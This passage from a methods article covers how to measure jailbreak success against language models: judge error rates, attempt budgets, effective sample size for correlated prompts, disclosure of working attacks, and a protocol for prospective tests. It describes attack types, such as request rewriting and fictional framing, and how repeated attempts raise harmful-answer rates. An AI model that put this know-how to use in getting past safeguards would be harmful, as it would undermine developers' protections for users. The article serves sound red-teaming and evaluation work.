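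Error rates measured on one set of answers may also be wrong for another. The judge used by Maple and colleagues flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in its human-labelled set. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers to jailbreaks, even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than the rest, so researchers can't correct the benchmark's results, or a new attack's score, with those error rates alone.

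A judge's false positives also add up when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any of 100 answers to a request. If these errors are independent, the attack will appear to succeed on 63% of requests even if every answer is harmless.

Asking the same judge again does little to help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings, though its judges rated whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. Adding more judges is not reliable either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for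 the same two models.

People need to read some of the answers that each new attack produces. Suppose an attack produces 600 answers and the judge flags 120 as harmful. People read all 120 and find that 60 are harmful. They also read a random 80 of the other 480 and find two more harmful answers, which suggests about 12 among the 480. The estimated success rate is (60 + 12)/600, or 12%, compared with the judge's 20%. People read 200 answers instead of 600, though an estimate based on two missed answers is imprecise.

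### How many attempts?

Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, 90 attempts give a 60% chance of success.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on one model reversed when both had the same limit on attempts. An attack that rewrites the request had succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 attempts, while one that sets the request in a fictional scene had succeeded 32% of the time with a single attempt. With up to five attempts each, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional one 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could make, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

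They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 100 times each. According to their stricter model judge, half of the 50 requests got at least one harmful answer, compared with none when the model answered each request once. A tester who gives a new attack 100 attempts should therefore give the plain request 100 attempts too. Otherwise, the tester may credit the attack with successes that came only from asking repeatedly.

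### What 600 prompts are worth

Prompts that share a technique partly repeat the same information, because a technique that works on one request will probably work on many others. A test with six new techniques and 100 prompts for each therefore provides less information than 600 independent prompts would.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how similar the results are within a technique. At 0, two prompts with the same technique are no more alike than any other two. At 1, every prompt with a given technique has the same result. For *n* prompts in total and *m* for each technique, the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information is roughly

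effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Kaur recommends this calculation for red-team tests. With 600 prompts, 100 for each technique, and a correlation of 0.5, the test is equivalent to 600/(1 + 99 × 0.5) = 600/50.5, or about 12 independent prompts. If half the attacks succeed, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points, compared with four points for 600 independent prompts. Kaur notes that the formula is an approximation and recommends using a statistical model of the correlated results to calculate the final interval.

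More prompts would hardly help, but more techniques would:

| Techniques | Prompts for each | Total prompts | Effective sample size, if *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 11.9 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 12.0 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 109.1 |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.74 between mathematics problems made from the same template, but only 0.037 between programming tasks from the same software project. With six techniques and 100 prompts for each, those correlations would give effective sample sizes of 8 and 129, respectively. Jailbreaks may be closer to the higher correlation, since success rates on GPT-5.1 in the grid from Fang and colleagues ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack.

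Ignoring the correlation makes results look far too certain. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from only ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95% because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates vary. Estimating the correlation from other questions and widening the intervals to match brought the figure close to 95%. A jailbreak tester could similarly estimate the correlation from a larger set of older techniques, if new techniques vary about as much as old ones.

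The effective sample size of 12 applies to claims about new techniques in general. If an operator wants to know only about these six techniques, the 100 prompts for each give a separate success rate with a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points.

Attempts need to be counted differently when the attacker adapts to earlier answers. Kaur counts 100 messages from an expert, each based on the last reply, as one attempt. A second independent attempt would have to start from scratch, preferably with a different person.

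### Testing, sharing and publishing a working attack

A working jailbreak can do harm, so testers can't treat it as ordinary research data. Maple and colleagues note that a company's terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing of its hosted models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful requests often led companies to suspend the researchers' accounts. It is safest to test a new attack on a downloadable model run on the tester's own computers, or through a programme the developer has authorised.

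Researchers should share a new attack first with the people who can fix the weakness it exploits. Maple and colleagues gave developers 14 days' notice before publishing benchmark results. Anthropic's estimates suggest that the same notice for a new attack would often be long enough to adjust a filter, but not to fix a basic design flaw.

When deciding what to publish, Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one. They asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether lack of information was the main thing holding attackers back. They kept the attacks private, and they withheld each model's results for particular types of harm until they could give proper margins of error.

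Publishing an attack's description but withholding its code now offers less protection than it once did. Fang and colleagues built agents that reproduced eight attacks from the text of papers alone, with success rates averaging only 4.5 percentage points below the published ones. A detailed description may therefore be almost as useful to an attacker as working code.

Responsible disclosure and temporal holdouts can conflict, because reporting an attack to a developer ends its value as an unseen test of that developer's later systems. The best compromise is to prepare the test in advance, run it within a few days and then report the attack. If the attack gives real help with something like a biological weapon, the tester should report it immediately, even if that ruins the test. Attacks that pose little danger are better candidates for a holdout kept secret for a year or more.

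### A protocol for a prospective test

The following procedure puts these precautions in order:

1. **Freeze the system.** Save the exact model, filters, hidden instructions and settings, and record the last date on which each one changed. If possible, keep a copy with the filters off.
2. **Fix the rules.** Before collecting any attacks, register which ones the test will admit, how it will score them and what result would change a decision. Publish a hash of the plan so that others can later check that it hasn't changed.
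3. **Collect attacks with evidence of their dates.** Record the earliest trace and the first confirmed copy. Ask the developer to search its private reports and training data for the same technique. Grade how new each attack is before running it.
4. **Check the copy.** Run each rebuilt attack on a model that is known to be vulnerable to it. If it fails there, repair it or report that the reproduction failed, but don't count it as an attack that the tested system resisted.
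5. **Set a fixed attack budget.** Give every attack the same limits on attempts, time and help from other models. Report the success rate after one attempt as well as after the full budget.
6. **Run controls.** Test older attacks and plain requests under the same limits, and repeat some of them at the end to look for changes in the system.
7. **Have people check the scores.** For each technique, they should read the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which attacks are new.
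8. **Count techniques.** Report the number of techniques, the result for each and the correlation within them. Base the overall margin of error on the effective sample size.
9. **Disclose, then delay release.** Report working attacks to the affected developers, publish the overall results once the notice period ends, and keep dangerous details private. From then on, treat each attack as an old one for any system whose developer has seen it.

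Outsiders can do most of this on their own with a downloadable model, though they still can't learn when its safety-training data ended or whether that data included the technique. With a hosted model, they also depend on the developer for several other steps:

| What the test needs | What an outsider can do alone | What only the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen system | Repeat older prompts to look for changes | Keep the same version running |
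| A reliable cutoff date | Use the release date as a rough substitute | Give the dates for safety training and filter updates |
| Proof that the attack is unseen | Search public sources | Search private reports and training data |
| Separate results for the model and its filters | Guess from how the system refuses | Run the model with its filters off |
| An unspent holdout | Send as few prompts as possible | Agree not to store the prompts or train on them |

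Release dates are a particularly risky substitute because the developer may change the filters after release. An outsider who knows only the release date should use attacks that appeared well after it, run them soon after they appear, and describe them as newer than the release rather than as unseen.
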